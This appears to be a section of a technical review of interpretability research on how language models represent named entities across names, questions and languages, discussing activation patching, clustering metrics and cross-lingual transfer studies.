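Researchers call this process *detokenization*. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that the MLPs supply a representation of the whole word before it appears in the activation at the word's last token. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took words that have their own token, such as "poor", and made the model read them in two pieces, such as "po" and "or". They then compared the resulting activations with those for the intact words. In Llama-2-7B, some splits led to nearly the same late-layer activation as the intact word, and others did not. The model predicted much the same continuations after "ad" and "vanced" as after "advanced". But it predicted "raft" after "advance" and "d", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word ("draft").

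Busigin and Pinter then patched single components from successful splits into failed ones. Splitting "poor" into "po" and "or" succeeds, while splitting "error" into "err" and "or" fails. Both end in "or", so only attention can bring the difference to the last position. Patching the second layer's attention output at that position closed 53% of the gap between the failed and the successful run. In pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", the same patch closed 1% of the gap, while patching that layer's MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings information about the earlier piece to the last position, where the MLP combines it with the last piece. Across twelve models, this happens mainly in the first 6% to 30% of the layers.

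These words are a simpler case than names, because Busigin and Pinter included only words that have their own token. The result also improved smoothly as they scaled the MLP's output up to its normal strength, which they take as evidence against the lookup of a stored entry. A name probably still needs some kind of lookup, since the meanings of "space" and "needle" don't indicate that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

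### Separating entities that share a name

A model can attend to earlier words to tell whether "Georgia" is the country or the American state, but in "Georgia held its elections, and Tbilisi was calm" the clue comes after the name. So Sakata and colleagues gave each model the sentence twice and took the activation from the second copy, where the model can use the whole sentence to interpret the name. Their scores therefore measure what a model can represent on a second reading, which may be better than what it represents on the first.

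They used about 160,000 sentences with labelled mentions of 7,877 entities, and tested GPT-2, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each entity they averaged the activations of all its mentions, then assigned every mention to the entity with the nearest average. Suppose the data contain five mentions of Barack Obama and five of Michelle Obama. Four of his and two of hers are nearest to his average. His cluster then has six mentions, four of them his, so its *purity* is 4/6, or 0.67. It contains four of his five mentions, so its *inverse purity* is 4/5, or 0.8. The harmonic mean of the two, the F1 score, is 0.73.

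Sakata and colleagues plotted F1 against how ambiguous a name is, and separately against how much an entity's names vary. The area under each curve (AUC) is roughly the average F1 across all levels of difficulty. At their best layers, the models reached an AUC of 0.8 to 0.9 for ambiguous names and 0.66 to 0.8 for varied ones. The table compares some of these scores with three baselines, including FastText, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context.

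| Vectors, reduced to 20 dimensions | AUC, ambiguous names | AUC, varied names |
|---|---|---|
| New random vector for each mention | 0.666 | 0.003 |
| One random vector for each name | 0.375 | 0.413 |
| FastText | 0.352 | 0.611 |
| GPT-2, best layer | 0.801 | 0.663 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0 | 0.381 | 0.290 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 8 | 0.868 | 0.817 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 32 | 0.877 | 0.635 |

For ambiguous names, most of the rise in Llama-2-7B happens between layer 0 (0.381) and layer 1 (0.808). The rise is slower for varied names, reaching 0.473 at layer 1 and 0.779 at layer 3. This makes sense because a single neighbouring word may be enough to tell the two Georgias apart, while linking two different names requires the model to assemble both and to have learned that they refer to the same entity. The later decline is clear only for varied names. Sakata and colleagues suggest that preparing the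 next word may interfere with identifying the entity.

All the models did noticeably worse when an entity's names had almost nothing in common. For example, the basketball team Saski Baskonia is also known as "Taugrés", and Llama-2-7B scored an F1 of 0.5 on it. Similar spelling probably helps with the easier cases. FastText, which has no access to context, scored 0.611 on varied names, not far below GPT-2.

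### What the reduction to 20 dimensions does

The scores come from activations that Sakata and colleagues had first reduced to 20 numbers. They had a good reason for this. In 4,096 dimensions, random vectors that contain no information about any entity score an F1 of 0.99, because each mention counts towards its own entity's average. If every entity has $n$ mentions, and each mention is a vector of $d$ independent standard normal numbers, the expected squared distances are

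$$d\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right) \text{ to its own average}, \qquad d\left(1+\tfrac{1}{n}\right) \text{ to another entity's average.}$$

With five mentions per entity, these are $0.8d$ and $1.2d$. In thousands of dimensions, random variation rarely overcomes this difference, so nearly every random vector is matched to the right entity. In 20 dimensions it often does, and with thousands of competing entities the score drops to 0.01.

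The 20 dimensions come from linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to find directions that keep mentions of the same entity close together and the averages of different entities far apart. They are therefore the dimensions that best separate these particular entities. A high score shows that such directions exist, as a successful probe would, but not that the full activations for one entity lie close together. Sakata and colleagues describe a split into training and test data for a separate linear probe, which scored about 0.9, but they describe none for the discriminant analysis.

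FastText vectors went through the same reduction and reached an F1 of 0.85 on the full dataset, as high as GPT-2 and close to Llama-2-7B's 0.91. So most of the score on the full dataset requires no context. There was no direct test of how much the labels contribute, because the random vectors, which had 20 dimensions from the start, did not go through the reduction.

The random baseline for ambiguous names is high, at 0.666, apparently because each mention is compared with only the two or three entities that share its name, and its contribution to its own entity's average counts for a lot. GPT-2 scores 0.535 on these names even at layer 0, before the model has used any context, while the other models score about 0.38. This is probably because GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token at the input, which makes the mentions differ from each other, and even irrelevant differences raise the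 score. Part of Llama-2-7B's rise from 0.381 to 0.868 may have the same cause. Irrelevant differences cannot explain the result for varied names, where random vectors score 0.003. The gain there over FastText, from 0.611 to 0.817, is more convincing evidence that mentions of one entity share something beyond their spelling.

An intervention by Sakata and colleagues gives some independent support. They asked Llama-2-13B whether X referred to A or B, replacing X with activations for a name. The wrong option was always a close neighbour, such as Nissan for Tesla. With activations from early layers, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, against 50% by chance, so later layers can use these activations to identify the entity. But an entity's F1 score correlated only weakly (0.18) with the model's success on it.

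### Regenerating a name from one vector

To regenerate a name from a single activation, Morand and colleagues took the activation at the name's last token and fed it back into the model as if it were an input token, alongside a *task vector* that prompts the model to write out the name. They trained only the task vector, not the model. As a control, they trained task vectors to regenerate random three-token sequences. Phi-2, which has 2.5 billion parameters, was among the models that regenerated about 65% of names, but it regenerated only 9% of the random sequences. When the original sentence was also in the input, it regenerated 93% of names and 19% of random sequences.

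Morand and colleagues conclude that models have specific mechanisms for entities. But they also found that a name's frequency in the training text mattered more than its length, and random sequences are presumably rarer than names, so the 9% is not quite a fair comparison. Rarity is a less plausible explanation for the 19%, since the model only had to copy three tokens from the sentence it was given.

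Their score counts a result as correct only if it matches the original wording, which is almost the opposite of a test for a shared representation. If "Rangoon" and "Yangon" led to identical activations, no method could recover which name was in the text. Phi-2 wrote "Yangon" for "Rangoon", and this counted as a failure, just like "Carlo Mazzone" for Roberto Mancini. The Rangoon activation still contained the right city but not the spelling, while the Mancini activation had apparently preserved only what kind of person he was. The 65% is therefore a lower bound on how often an activation identifies the entity, and it also shows that many activations still contain the specific name used. An activation that is the sum of an entity part and a name part would fit both this result and the clusters that Sakata and colleagues found.

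Averaging the activations over all tokens of a name made the name easier to regenerate. At the input layer, the average produced the correct name 51% of the time, compared with 33% for the last token alone, although the pieces sometimes came out in the wrong order, as in "YALIT" for "ITALY". The last token, which is the usual choice, was better for recovering facts about the entity. A linear map fitted on 50 landmarks predicted the right country for other landmarks 74% of the time from last-token activations, and did worse with averaged ones.

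Morand and colleagues call their method the *Entity Lens* when they apply it to every token of a text. In one example, they gave Phi-2 the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark". At the token "Lights", the lens produced "Paris, the City of Light" from layer 11, "City of Lights" from layer 21 and "Paris" from layer 26. The phrase doesn't contain the word "Paris", so a nickname can lead to an activation from which the model writes the usual name.

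Each layer has its own task vector, and these vectors are not very similar to each other, but the one trained on layer 20 produced sensible names from the other layers in the same example. A task vector trained with the sentence present got 93% of names right with the sentence and 41% without it. One trained without the sentence got 64% right without it and 15% when it was added. A random vector got 0% in both set-ups. These results are only indirect evidence that entity representations do not depend on the layer, because a task vector affects what the model does with an activation, and the same vector could work on rather different activations.

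### Descriptions without a name

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Llama-3-70B descriptions of objects and asked for the matching word. The model answered correctly in 79.5% of cases after one worked example and in 89.5% after 24. They then measured how similar the activations for different objects were to each other, and whether this pattern of similarities changed with the examples in the prompt. With 24 or more examples, the pattern correlated at about 0.97 with the pattern for 120 examples. The structure is therefore stable, but this doesn't show whether the prompts lead to the same representation or to different ones that can be translated into each other, because rotating all the vectors together would leave their similarities unchanged. The comparison also covers only descriptions, not names.

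*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared descriptions with names, using 200 common nouns and three small models. Each prompt gave a description followed by "This object is called", and the study took the activation at "called", where the name should come next. It compared this activation with the one at the end of the correct name, in a sentence without the description, and with the activations for ten other names of similar familiarity and length. The score was 1 if the correct name was the most similar, 1/2 if it came second, and so on. At the best middle layers, scores averaged 0.76, 0.90 and 0.91 in the three models, where chance would give 0.27. The scores hardly changed when the study removed the directions most closely tied to the name as a word, so the similarity does not seem to be just a prediction of the next token.

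His interventions gave weaker results. He copied the activation at "called" into a prompt that contained no description and measured how much more likely the name became. Halfway through the network, this activation raised the log-probability of the name by only 0.06 to 0.15 more than activations from unrelated descriptions did, and by no more than one from the description of a similar object. Three quarters of the way through, the advantage over unrelated descriptions was between 4.6 and 13.1, but by that depth the activation may simply contain the predicted word. In the middle layers, the activation after a description resembles the one for the name, but there is little evidence that the network can use it in the same way.

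Both experiments concern kinds of object, and the evidence for individuals is less direct. Cárdenas Piepereit cites Biran and colleagues, who studied questions that depend on an unnamed intermediate entity, such as the performer in a question about the spouse of a song's performer. They found that models identify this entity in the early layers and take the next step in much later ones. Copying a late activation back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. This suggests that a description can lead to a usable representation of a particular person, though sometimes too late for the layers that would use it.

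### Do the answers agree?

If two names led to fully equivalent representations, a model would give the same answers for both. Nishida and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia redirects, which forward readers from a title such as "NYT" to the article on The New York Times. They asked 13 models for 14,672 facts, using the article's title and at least one other name for each. The models were most consistent across differences in spelling, such as "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee", and less so across common errors. They were least consistent across aliases and abbreviations, especially initialisms. Larger models tended to do better within several model families, but no model was fully consistent.

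In a preliminary test on another set of questions, changing the name changed whether Pythia-12B answered correctly in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. This figure understates the problem, because the 6,775 pairs with two wrong answers count as consistent. Of the roughly 7,100 questions that the model answered correctly under the article's title, it got about 40% wrong under the other name. It also answered some questions correctly only under the other name. For example, it gave the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one for "Pepillo II", the same man.

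Sakata and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked Llama-2-7B about the founding dates and headquarters of 40 organisations, using different names for each. When an organisation's names were similar, an average of 71% of the answers agreed with the most common one, compared with 39% when the names were very different. They did not check whether the answers were correct, and the model may also have learned less about the organisations with very different names. Some conflicting answers were close, such as 1847 for "Holy Cross Brothers" and 1845 for "Brothers of Holy Cross", so the two names may have led to overlapping information. But *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) reports that varying how a question names its subject has no significant effect, and that the prompt's fluency matters more. Both findings could hold if some names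 help and others hurt, because many individual answers can then change while the average stays level.

Facts learned under one name seem to be partly available under others. If the facts under each name were separate, accuracy under a name should depend only on how often that name occurs in the training text. Nishida and colleagues found that the total frequency of the entity, under all its names, also predicted accuracy. In Pythia-12B, this correlation was 0.14 after they controlled for the frequency of the name in the question. For article titles, the frequency of the title itself added almost nothing once they took the entity's total into account. The 0.14 correlation is weak, however, and it could also arise if facts about famous entities are easier to guess.

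Pythia-12B cannot reliably state whether two names belong to the same entity. Nishida and colleagues asked it questions such as whether NYT is an initialism for The New York Times. It answered yes for 33% of the true pairs and no for 71% of the false ones, an average of 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. Pythia-12B was not trained to follow instructions, so it may be bad at yes-or-no questions. But its scores on these questions were similar for initialisms and for long forms of names, while its factual answers were much less consistent for initialisms. The ability to state that two names belong to one entity therefore does not seem to determine whether facts carry over between them.

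## Is an entity's representation reused from one question to another?

"Who owns Beats Music?" and "Where is Beats Music based?" contain the same name but require different facts about the company. A model could build a separate representation of the company for each question, or use the same representation for both and extract different facts from it. The usual account of how language models recall facts implies that they reuse the same representation, and researchers have tested this by moving representations from one question to another.

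### The standard account of factual recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, developed the account from experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J. For each model they used about 1,200 facts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). To trace how information reaches the last position, where the model predicts the answer, they blocked attention from that position to other words, a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the entity's name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. So the last position seems to receive the relation first and information about the entity afterwards.

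Geva and colleagues then examined the activation at the last token of the name. They converted it into scores for all the tokens in the model's vocabulary, as the model's final step would, and looked at the 50 highest. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share of these 50 tokens that also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the entity rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J for the average of the name's input vectors. The early MLPs added most of this information. Some of it was wrong. The tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Bangkok" as well as "Jakarta".

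In the last step, attention in the upper layers extracts the answer from the name's activation. Geva and colleagues observed this in about 70% of predictions. They also found that attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, often store links between entities and attributes in their own weights. The activation may then only need to identify Beats Music, and the head supplies "Apple". In either case, the early layers can build the entity's representation without information about the question, so one representation could serve many questions.

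A model necessarily reuses an entity's representation when two questions are identical up to and including the name. In "Beats Music is owned by" and "Beats Music is based in", the activations at the name are the same at every layer because attention only runs backwards, so the only open issue is how later layers use them. In "The owner of Beats Music is", the relation comes first, and the model could represent the company differently for each question. Tests of reuse are therefore most informative when the questions differ before the name. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Nanda and colleagues that the lookup of facts about a subject does not depend on the text before the subject, which suggests that models reuse the representation in this case too.

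### Swapping an entity's representation

Huang and colleagues based RAVEL (2024) on such swaps. RAVEL is a benchmark for methods that try to separate the different pieces of information in a representation. According to Chen and colleagues, it swaps entity representations between prompts about different attributes, and also takes some from generic sentences about the entity.

Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, swapped activations between prompts to test whether recall works like a function, with the entity as its input and the relation as the operation. Suppose a model is given "The capital of France is", and its activation for "France" is replaced with the one for "Japan" from "The currency of Japan is". If the model represents Japan in the same way for both relations, it should answer "Tokyo". The experiments used Llama-2-7B and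 Mistral 7B, and took the entity's activations from the first 15 of their 32 layers. For six relations, swapping the activations gave the same answer as changing the name in the prompt in 92.4% to 97.1% of cases.

Wang and Xu also tried the order "Given France, its capital is", for which success ranged from 95.3% to 97.3%. Here the name comes before the relation, so the activations at the name cannot depend on the relation. Any failures must come from the procedure, for example from using the activation at the name's last token for all of its tokens. These results are therefore a useful baseline for prompts that mention the relation first. The average success rate over the six relations was 96.5% with the name first and 94.6% with the relation first. Mentioning the relation first therefore seems to lower the success rate by only about two percentage points, which suggests that an entity's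 representation is mostly reused from one question to another.

However, Wang and Xu tested only facts that the models already recalled correctly, and scored only the first token of the answer. They also counted a swap as a complete success whenever the right token ranked first, even if its lead over the alternatives was much smaller than after a real change of name.

### Two ways to reuse a change

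Chen and colleagues measure the size of the effect. They replace SLIB with JDeveloper in one question, record the result, and use it to predict in two ways what the same replacement will do in another question.

Suppose the source questions ask for the programming language and the target question asks for the developer. *Hidden reuse* adds the recorded change in activations halfway through the network, so the remaining layers could extract the developer from it when processing the target question. *Direct reuse* adds only the change in the source questions' output scores, so the network never processes the new entity when answering the target question.

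For each question, both methods predict the change in the contrast between "Oracle Corporation" and "Java", where a change towards that question's own answer is positive. As before, $s$ is half the sum of the two changes and gives the relation-selective part, while $h$ is half their difference and gives the shared movement towards "Oracle Corporation".

The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Developer question, $\delta c_1$ | Language question, $\delta c_2$ | $s$ | $h$ | Mean error |
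|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real replacement | 5 | −3 | 1 | 4 | – |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Hidden reuse | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Direct reuse | 3 | −5 | −1 | 4 | 2 |

Here the real replacement raises "Oracle Corporation" relative to "Java" even in the question about the programming language, though less than in the question about the developer. Hidden reuse removes 75% of the no-change error, since the mean error falls from 4 to 1. Yet its prediction for $s$ is 0, exactly as if nothing had changed. The overall score does not reveal this failure, because the mean error over a pair of questions is always the larger of the error in $s$ and the error in $h$:

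$$\frac{|e_s + e_h| + |e_s - e_h|}{2} = \max(|e_s|, |e_h|)$$

When the shared part is large, a method can score well by predicting that part alone.

The last row assumes that each source question responds exactly as the target question about the same relation does. Direct reuse then predicts $\delta c_1$ from the language question, where the contrast has the opposite sign, so the prediction is $-\delta c_2 = 3$. Likewise, it predicts $-\delta c_1 = -5$ for $\delta c_2$. These predictions give the correct $h$ but the wrong sign for $s$. Something similar happened in the experiment with the smallest model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Direct reuse from questions about the other relation reduced the error in $h$ from 2.57 to 1.51 nats (units of natural logarithm) but nearly doubled the error in $s$, from 1.29 to 2.54.

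### How much transfers

Chen and colleagues tested six models from three families on 140 English questions, in 35 blocks of four. The questions always differed in wording before the name, so the name's activations could depend on the question. The table shows the share of the no-change error that hidden reuse removed when the source questions asked about the other relation. A negative number means the error grew.

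| Model | Overall, plain text | Overall, with start marker | Selective part, plain text | Selective part, with start marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 45.2% | – | 8.7% | – |
| Llama 1B | 49.4% | 56.5% | −11.4% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 22.4% | 67.8% | −9.8% | 35.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 51.2% | – | 50.2% | – |
| Llama 8B | 46.2% | 40.8% | 19.7% | 2.6% |
| Gemma 9B | 13.6% | 65.0% | −7.3% | 48.7% |

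The start marker is a special token that Llama and Gemma normally receive at the beginning of every text (Qwen does not use one). The original protocol left it out. Other researchers have found that Gemma-2 works poorly without it, which probably explains Gemma's low scores on plain text. With the marker restored, hidden reuse removed 58% to 68% of the error for Gemma 2B across the original questions and two sets with new entities. The marker also makes the real changes larger, so the percentages with and without it are not strictly comparable.

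On plain text, the results for Qwen and Llama mostly held up with new entities. The two larger models removed 42% to 50% of the error, and the two small ones removed 38% to 50%. Size made no consistent difference to this share. But on the second new set, none of the small models passed the test that counted how many blocks improved on predicting no change. In chat format, the share of error removed fell to 35% for Qwen 7B and 20% for Llama 8B.

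The transferred change carried information about the particular entity. When Chen and colleagues substituted the change from a different replacement, such as Apache Derby to OpenLayers, the error in the small models was larger than the error from predicting no change. The same substitution barely changed the error in Qwen 7B.

Hidden reuse had a much smaller advantage over direct reuse when the sources asked about the same relation as the target, because direct reuse could then copy the right kind of answer. The gap narrowed from 0.55–5.05 nats to 0.20–0.90 nats, except for Gemma on plain text. A planned test of the remaining advantage failed on all six models. Adding the change to the activations therefore seems to help mostly because the model can then extract the attribute that the target question asks about.

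### Does each question extract its own answer?

The evidence for this is weak for the small models on plain text. Hidden reuse reduced the error in $h$ by 34% to 62%, but it did not reliably reduce the error in $s$ for any small model on any of the three sets of entities. In Llama 1B, on the original questions, it removed almost half the overall error but increased the error in $s$, much as in the invented example. One reason may be that there was little to predict, since only 9% of the variation in this model's contrast was specific to the question, compared with 38% in Qwen 7B.

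The large shared part may result from how models recall facts. Chen and colleagues mention earlier findings that some attention heads add information about the subject whatever the relation, while other components depend on the relation. Heads of the first kind would promote both "Oracle Corporation" and "Java" in every question about JDeveloper, and would produce a shared shift if they promoted one more than the other.

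Small models do not always fail. In chat format, hidden reuse reduced the error in $s$ by 41% for Llama 1B and 22% for Qwen 0.5B. For Gemma 2B with its start marker, the reduction was 36% on the original questions and at least 40% on the new ones. Among the larger models on plain text, hidden reuse reduced the error by 34% to 37% on the new sets for both Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, while the change from a different replacement reduced it by at most 5%.

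Chen and colleagues tested the idea more directly in another experiment. They recorded the change from SLIB-type to JDeveloper-type names in two prompts that ask for no particular attribute, "Tell me about X." and "What do you know about X?". They then added this same change at the name's tokens in both target questions. Because the added vectors are identical, any shift towards each question's own answer must come from how the model's layers process the vectors in that question.

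The error in $s$ fell in 60 to 83 of 99 blocks, depending on the model. The average reduction ranged from 0.16 nats for Llama 1B to 1.69 for Qwen 7B. In every model, the neutral change did better than random changes of the same size and better than the neutral change for a different replacement. The result for Llama 1B is not significant after correction for all 223 tests in the study. At least in the other five models, these results are good evidence for a shared representation that different questions can use. They would be hard to explain if a model could represent the entity usefully only after processing the question.

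All these scores measure changes in the relative probability of two given answers, which the models rarely produced in that exact form. In the small models on plain text, the median total probability of all the scored answers was between about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 250 million. When scoring each token of an answer, Chen and colleagues also supplied the tokens before it. When the models wrote freely after a single transfer, only 5% to 23% of their answers matched the answer after a real replacement. Accurately predicting the contrast between two answers therefore does not provide a reliable way to change what a model writes.

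### Why the transfer is incomplete

Hidden reuse leaves about half the error, partly because some of the information has already moved out of the name's tokens by halfway through the network. That part of the error would remain even if the model represented an entity in the same way in every question. When Chen and colleagues copied the change token by token, with the models' usual start markers, the share of error removed fell from a guaranteed 100% at the input to between 46% and 70% at half depth.

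They also patched only the name's tokens, using the change that the target question itself would have produced there. In the first half of the network, this worked only somewhat better than using the change from the other question. So the activations at the name appear largely interchangeable between questions, and much of the remaining error probably comes from information that has moved to other words. Near the end of the network, patching the words after the name with the target question's own change removed most of the error, but using the change from a question about another relation removed far less. This fits the standard account, in which the last positions eventually contain the answer to one particular question.

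The path from the name to the answer varied more between models than the account implies. When Chen and colleagues blocked attention from the answer positions to the name in the upper half of the network, Qwen and Llama lost at least 85% of the benefit of the transferred change, but Gemma lost less than half. Blocking attention to most of the other words instead left Llama's benefit nearly intact, halved Gemma's and removed most of Qwen's. Llama seems to read the entity directly from its name, consistent with the account, whereas Qwen also relies on the words in between.

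The representation also appears to be spread over the tokens of the name. Chen and colleagues compared token-by-token copying with 90 ways of adding a single vector. On two sets of entities not used to choose the vector, the best of the 90 removed 13% to 48% of the error, while copying removed 47% to 70%. The two methods also differ in other ways, such as which words they alter, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra tokens. But it suggests that the activation at the last token of a name, which most studies use, misses some of what the model could reuse.

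### Why one study finds 95% and the other about 50%

Wang and Xu's numbers are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, although the first could be read as showing nearly complete reuse and the second only partial reuse. Suppose a correct answer starts 3 nats behind its nearest rival. Changing the name in the text puts it 5 nats ahead, while transferring the representation puts it 1 nat ahead. By Wang and Xu's standard, the transfer succeeds because the top answer is the same in both cases. By Chen and colleagues' standard, half the error remains, because the transfer shifts the answer by 4 nats and changing the name shifts it by 8.

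It does not seem to matter whether a study replaces activations or adds a change to them. When Chen and colleagues tried both at the name's tokens, the errors differed by at most 0.06 nats. The choice of facts may matter more. Wang and Xu kept only facts that their models had learned, whereas Chen and colleagues chose their questions before measuring any model's output. If a model hasn't learned who developed JDeveloper, even a perfect representation of JDeveloper won't produce the right answer. The two studies also intervene at different depths. Swapping activations throughout the first half of the network makes the new entity available to later words from the start, while a change added only at the halfway point comes too late to affect some of the processing of those words.

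### One vector for many tasks

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, takes vectors that make a model more likely to say a certain word and tests which tasks use them. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once.

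To find the vectors, the researchers measured how a small change in the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ affects the final activations at the same and later positions, and averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Combining the matrix $J_\ell$ with the model's final step gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The vector for "France" is the direction that, on average over many contexts, most directly raises the score of "France" as an output now or later.

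The test of reuse replaces France with China in the model's activations on prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". If an activation has a coordinate of 5 along the France vector and 0 along the China vector, the intervention swaps the two numbers and leaves everything outside those two directions unchanged. It makes the same swap for every prompt, at every token position in a band of middle layers. In this example, the model answered with China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt.

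The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40%), across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They tended to fail when the original activation had only a weak component along the relevant vector, so the model may have represented those items in some other way. The basic method has vectors only for items whose names are a single token, which probably excludes "JDeveloper", although the study describes extensions for longer names.

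Despite the success with countries, the study lists one-step factual recall among the tasks that do not require these vectors. Both findings could be true if the model represents France in more than one way. Altering a vector could then change the answer, even though the model would still find the answer if the vector were missing. The vectors make up only a small part of what the model represents. In another experiment, a few such vectors could reproduce a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance in the activation for a concept, taken from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name.

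A test with eight short passages shows that a model may use an entity's representation for some tasks but not others. One passage was in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the vectors for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question. After the swap, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", and gave the franc instead of the peseta as the old currency. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The Spanish vector was active in all these tasks, but only the answers to questions about the language depended on it. For the other tasks, the model must have used a separate representation of the language or relied on the Spanish words themselves.

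## Are representations of an entity shared between languages, and between text and images?

Models seem to have representations that respond to the same entity in several languages, or in both text and pictures, even though the words for it change in translation and a picture may contain no words. However, a model that can state a fact in one language often cannot state it in another.

### Moving a concept between translations

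In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) copied activations from one translation prompt into another in Llama-2-7B. Each prompt gave five examples of words translated between two languages, then a sixth word to translate. For example, the source prompt might translate "book" from German to Italian, and the target prompt "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the activation at the source prompt's last token into the same position in the target prompt, one layer at a time. When the activation came from layers 0 to 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon". From layers 12 to 16, it gave the Italian word for "lemon", and from later layers, the Italian word for "book". So the last position receives the output language a few layers before it receives the concept.

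To move only the concept, Dumas and colleagues patched the last token of the word to be translated, starting at a chosen layer and continuing through all later ones. If the patch started at layer 15 or earlier, the model output the source prompt's concept, "book", in Chinese, the language of the receiving prompt. This doesn't yet show that the representation is independent of language, because the model could have a specifically German representation of "book" and be able to translate from German to Chinese.

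They tested this by averaging. Suppose the activation for a concept $C$ in language $\ell_i$ is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$. The average over $k$ languages is then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

which leaves the concept intact. If each language instead had its own representation of the concept, the average would be a mixture that no translation mechanism is suited to. When Dumas and colleagues patched in the average of five prompts with different language pairs, the probability of the right Chinese word went up. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages did not have this effect. They found the same improvement with averages across languages in five other models.

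Chinese was among the five languages that supplied the word, which weakens the result because the average already contained some of the activation for the Chinese answer. A second experiment by Dumas and colleagues avoids this problem by using no English source words and patching the averaged activations into a prompt that asks for a definition in English. The resulting definitions were about as close to those in a multilingual dictionary as the ones the model wrote when given the English word.

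These experiments used simple words such as "book", which refer to kinds of thing rather than individuals. For facts about individuals, Dumas and colleagues cite Fierro and colleagues, who found that much of factual recall in models works the same way across languages, although information about the concept reaches the last position before information about the output language does.

### Features that respond in several languages

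*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The study used a learned dictionary of features, similar to a sparse autoencoder's. Of the 27 features it grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were among the strongest influences on the answer in all three.

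The researchers then replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in English, French and Chinese. They also replaced the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", and the model gave a synonym in the right language. This second swap needed about four times the natural activation to take effect, and the researchers used six times. The features influence the answer in all three languages, but because the interventions were so strong, it is uncertain how much the features normally contribute.

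To see how common such features are, the researchers translated paragraphs on many topics and measured the overlap between versions, dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in either. Translations overlapped more than unrelated paragraphs did, mostly in the middle layers and only slightly in the first and last. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. The difference between the models was most noticeable for pairs of languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

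Features shared between languages can be more strongly connected to one of them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the multilingual features for "large" had stronger direct connections to the English output than to outputs in other languages. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, converted intermediate activations into words and found that when Llama-3.1-70B wrote a noun in French, its middle-layer activations often converted to the English word. This happened more in models with less diverse training data.

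### Facts that stay in one language

If all languages led to the same representation of an entity, and the model stored its facts with that representation, the model should be able to recall the same facts in every language. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tested this with facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer, Tobias Meister, had an article only on the German Wikipedia. The test has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages. The *transfer score* is the share of correct answers in the other languages, counting only questions that the model answers correctly in the source language, which is the language of the article.

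The best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, had transfer scores of 67% and 65%. These scores appear to include the source language, where success is automatic. Excluding it would lower the 65% to about 62%. Real transfer could be lower still, because a fact without a Wikipedia article in some language may still appear in other text in that language. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models knew more of the facts, but the transfer score rose little beyond 14 billion parameters.

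Models transfer facts between languages much better when the languages share a script. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred every fact from German to Indonesian, two unrelated languages that both use the Latin alphabet, but only 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) found the same pattern in five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. After controlling for how well each model reads each language, it found that a shared script raised accuracy by 12 to 13 percentage points on two sets of questions, while a shared language family had no significant effect.

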